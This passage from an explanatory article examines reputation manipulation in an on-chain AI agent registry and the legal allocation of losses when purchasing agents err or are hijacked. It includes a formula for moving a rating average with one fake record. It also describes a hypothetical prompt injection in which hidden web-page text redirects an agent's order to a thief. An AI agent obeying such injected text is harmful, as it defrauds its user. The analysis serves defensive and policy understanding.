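| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
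| Median cost of one feedback record | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no description file, and the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of the agents. Some of this is innocent, because platforms register identities in bulk and hand them out to users. The share of agents with a listed service, 3% to 15%, may still overstate how many work, because the paper counts addresses declared in the agents' files, even though its abstract refers to live service addresses.

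Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which wallet first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and grouping reviewers whose money led back to the same source. This method can wrongly group strangers who got their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent and gave the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

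The scores would be unreliable even if reviewers didn't coordinate. The standard lets a reviewer enter almost any number under any label, so a rating out of 5, a rating out of 100 and a monthly revenue in dollars can all go into one average. The only fixed rule stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, and an owner can get around that by using a new wallet.

A single record can also move an average as far as the reviewer likes. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a reviewer who wants the average to be *t* enters

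*(n + 1)t − nm*.

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent that, but inflating an average with false praise would still be easy. Among ratings that appeared to use that scale, one extra score of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90.

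Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback records contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that most of these agents require for a purchase. Median payments per agent were only $0.70, but that is still 259 times the cost of a false rating.

In fairness to the standard's designers, they warn against using the plain average and expect other services to pick out credible reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet, and they propose six repairs:

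- Define one test for whether an agent is active, and hide the agents that fail it.
- Give each type of score a fixed unit and range, with one standard overall rating.
- Replace the average with a median or similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require evidence of a payment or task, or at least show how many ratings have it.
- Make influence expensive, for example by requiring a deposit that a reviewer can lose after a dispute.
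- Group wallets with a common source of money, cap each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-rating to the owner's whole group.

These repairs depend on one another. A median resists manipulation only while most ratings are honest, and on Base about 93% of ratings came from flagged reviewers. Requiring proof of payment wouldn't stop an operator from buying its own service through a second wallet, since it would get the price back and pay only the transaction fee. Grouping wallets would make that harder, but an operator could still fund each wallet from a different source.

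### When a reputable agent goes bad

Even an honest record describes only the agent's past. If somebody compromises a selling agent that has 1,000 genuine ratings averaging 98, and the first 20 victims all rate it zero, its average falls only to about 96. A buyer who looked at the last 20 ratings would notice, but those 20 customers would already have lost their money. Victims who never discover the loss won't leave a bad rating.

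Mittal suggests that old evidence should expire whenever an operator changes the model behind its agent. This helps when an update makes the agent worse, provided the operator reports the change. A prompt injection or poisoned memory doesn't change the model, so the old ratings would remain.

A dishonest seller can also build up a good reputation by delivering, say, 200 cheap orders, then take the money for an expensive order and not deliver it. Under ERC-8004, the seller could buy an identity with a good history instead, because an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the feedback belongs to the identity.

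### When an order binds the buyer

Once money is missing, the law has to determine who bears the loss. The first issue is whether the employer has a valid contract with the wholesaler.

In US law, a computer program is not a legal agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions. The employer therefore can't normally avoid being bound by an order by arguing that its software placed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds such contracts if the electronic agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws date from around 2000, and neither specifies whether a hijacked agent's order is attributable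 to the agent's user.

The company that operates the software can be an agent in the legal sense. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a principal is bound by someone's acts if its own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that person could act for it, even if the person broke private instructions. An agent can't create this authority just by claiming to have it. A mandate signed by the office manager would therefore help the wholesaler much more than the operator's own claim of authority.

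### Rules for disputed payments

A buyer may also try to get the money back through a bank or card company. The US rules depend on how the agent paid, as Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* and FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer* explain.

| How the agent paid | Main US rule | What happens if the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's bank account or debit card | Regulation E | The payment probably counts as authorised, because the consumer gave the agent access |
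| A consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | It probably counts as authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed |
| A business bank transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | It generally binds the business if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith |
| A stablecoin, through the x402 payment system | No comparable rule | The buyer has no right to reverse it |

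If a thief copies the agent's payment token and uses it elsewhere, banks and courts can treat that as ordinary fraud, according to Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays*. A hijacked agent is harder to classify because the user did give it access. FBT Gibbons notes that the US consumer finance regulator hasn't directly addressed payments in which an agent stayed within its settings but did something its user didn't want.

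The office manager's employer has fewer rights than a consumer. The US cap of $50 on liability for unauthorised credit-card use covers business cards, but a firm with cards for ten or more employees can agree to different terms with the issuer. Stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, offer the least protection. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires their issuers to hold reserves but gives buyers no general right to dispute a purchase.

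The EU's payment services directive, PSD2, requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. A consumer normally bears at most €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The UK has a similar rule with a £35 limit. Businesses can agree to weaker protection under both regimes. Both rules depend mainly on whether the payer consented, so they leave much the same uncertainty about an agent that misuses genuine consent.

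Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint check, already moves liability for fraud from European merchants to card issuers. Agent purchases can pass that check. Visa reported live purchases by agents in Europe in July 2026, each linked to a verified user and the user's instruction.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers injuries, damage to private property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't compensate an employer whose only loss was overpaying for chairs.

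### Card-network rules for registered agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. According to Mondaq, companies that offer such payments must register, verify the user's instructions and enforce limits that match them. FBT Gibbons reports that Mastercard's public transaction rules don't yet mention agents, although its Agent Pay programme does.

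It isn't clear how much Visa's rules protect a cardholder whose agent makes a mistake. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". But Evidora's *Agentic Commerce, June 2026* reports that Visa's zero-liability guarantee covers purchases started by agents. Both can be true if the guarantee applies when a stranger misuses the card and the clause applies when the user's own agent acts. That reading would still leave it unclear who bears the loss from a hijacked agent, which belongs to the user but is controlled by a stranger.

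TinyFish found that neither Visa nor Mastercard publishes a dispute code for agent errors or a standard way to submit the agent's instructions as evidence. Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but these don't record why the agent chose one product over another. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says that agent purchases have no special liability shift. If the agent and its payment token pass the normal checks, the issuer generally bears the risk of fraud. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* says the next contest in payments will be over who is liable when an authorised business agent makes a wrong purchase.

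American Express has gone furthest towards covering agents' mistakes. It announced Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, and its *The next generation of commerce* sets out preliminary terms. The cover will apply to its US credit cards if a registered agent sends the company the customer's approved instructions and then buys something that doesn't match them. The customer must first try to return the goods. The company may refuse claims that depend on vague wishes such as "best" or "really nice".

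So a customer who asked for 40 chairs and got 60 would have a good claim, while one who asked for "the best chairs under $6,000" might not. The cover has been promised but is not yet available. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) and etailment's *American Express* (2026) report that the system for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations in October.

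American Express also distinguishes errors from attacks. *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* (Musat, 2026) reports that the company would treat a purchase by a compromised agent as fraud rather than agent error, and would protect merchants from chargebacks when an authorised agent makes a mistake. Someone would have to establish whether the agent was compromised or mistaken before applying these rules.

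### The chair purchase, hijacked and stolen

Suppose hidden text on a web page makes the office manager's agent send the 40 chairs to a storage unit at Unit 9, Harbour Road, where a thief collects them. The employer has paid $5,920 with a company card. The wholesaler has a strong argument that the order binds the employer, because it came from the employer's real agent. That argument would be weaker if the mandate named the office address, or if a storage unit was an odd enough destination for office chairs that the wholesaler should have called.

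The outcome of the card dispute could depend on the network. Under Visa's clause, the employer might have to pay as if it had placed the order itself. Under American Express's approach, the purchase would count as fraud, and the card company or the wholesaler could bear the loss. If the employer bears it, it can try to recover the money from the operator for failing to protect the agent. According to Mondaq, such claims will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The contract may also cap what the operator owes.

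Suppose instead that the operator changed the address to steal the chairs. The wholesaler received the same message as before. The employer chose this operator and let it place orders, so apparent authority may again leave the employer with the loss, even though the operator acted for its own benefit. The employer has a much clearer legal claim this time, because the operator stole from it. But if the operator has vanished, a bond or an insurer's collateral would be worth more than the right to sue.

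If a stranger instead uses a stolen card through an honest operator, the wholesaler normally bears the loss, unless the purchase passed an authentication check that shifts liability to the card issuer.

### Where the loss should fall

Merchants argue that they shouldn't pay for a mistake by software they can't inspect. A wholesaler that ships exactly what the agent ordered has done its job, and a customer who regrets the purchase can easily blame the agent. Mondaq adds that merchants already bear many of these losses, and that a large merchant can pass them on to the agent's provider by contract, while a small one usually can't. Agents may also add to the number of card disputes. Musat cites a forecast by Mastercard and Ethoca that disputes worldwide will rise from nearly 261 million in 2025 to 324 million in 2028.

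Banks can reply that they saw only a valid card and an approved amount. They want liability to depend on where the error entered the purchase, as the six banks proposed. They could protect themselves simply by refusing payments by agents, but that would also block customers whose agents work properly.

Consumers also have a good argument against bearing the loss, because they can't read the agent's code or choose its safeguards, and they usually can't tell whether it was hijacked. In an August 2026 survey by the payments company NMI, cited by etailment, 58% of 1,000 US adults feared that an agent would buy the wrong item and 60% that it would overspend. But Greenwood points out in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that the consumer chose the agent and gave it access to her money. If she never had to pay for a bad purchase, she would also have less reason to set a sensible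 spending limit.

The operator is often the party best placed to prevent the loss, because it chooses the model, controls the tools and keeps the logs. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $1 per purchase and cuts the risk of a hijacking from 0.2% to 0.05%. On $6,000 purchases, it prevents an average loss of $9 per purchase. An operator will buy the safeguard if it has to pay for hijackings, but otherwise it can save $1 per purchase by going without.

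That is a good reason to make operators liable for hijackings by default, with users responsible for their own instructions and sellers for false listings. Business customers can already ask for this in their contracts. Wagner and Mushahwar's *Who Said 'Buy'?* advises companies to check who is responsible if an agent is compromised and whether they can get its logs. But one successful attack could bankrupt a small operator, so the rule would need bonds or insurance behind it. The rule also wouldn't help people who run free agent software on their own computers, because they are their own operators.
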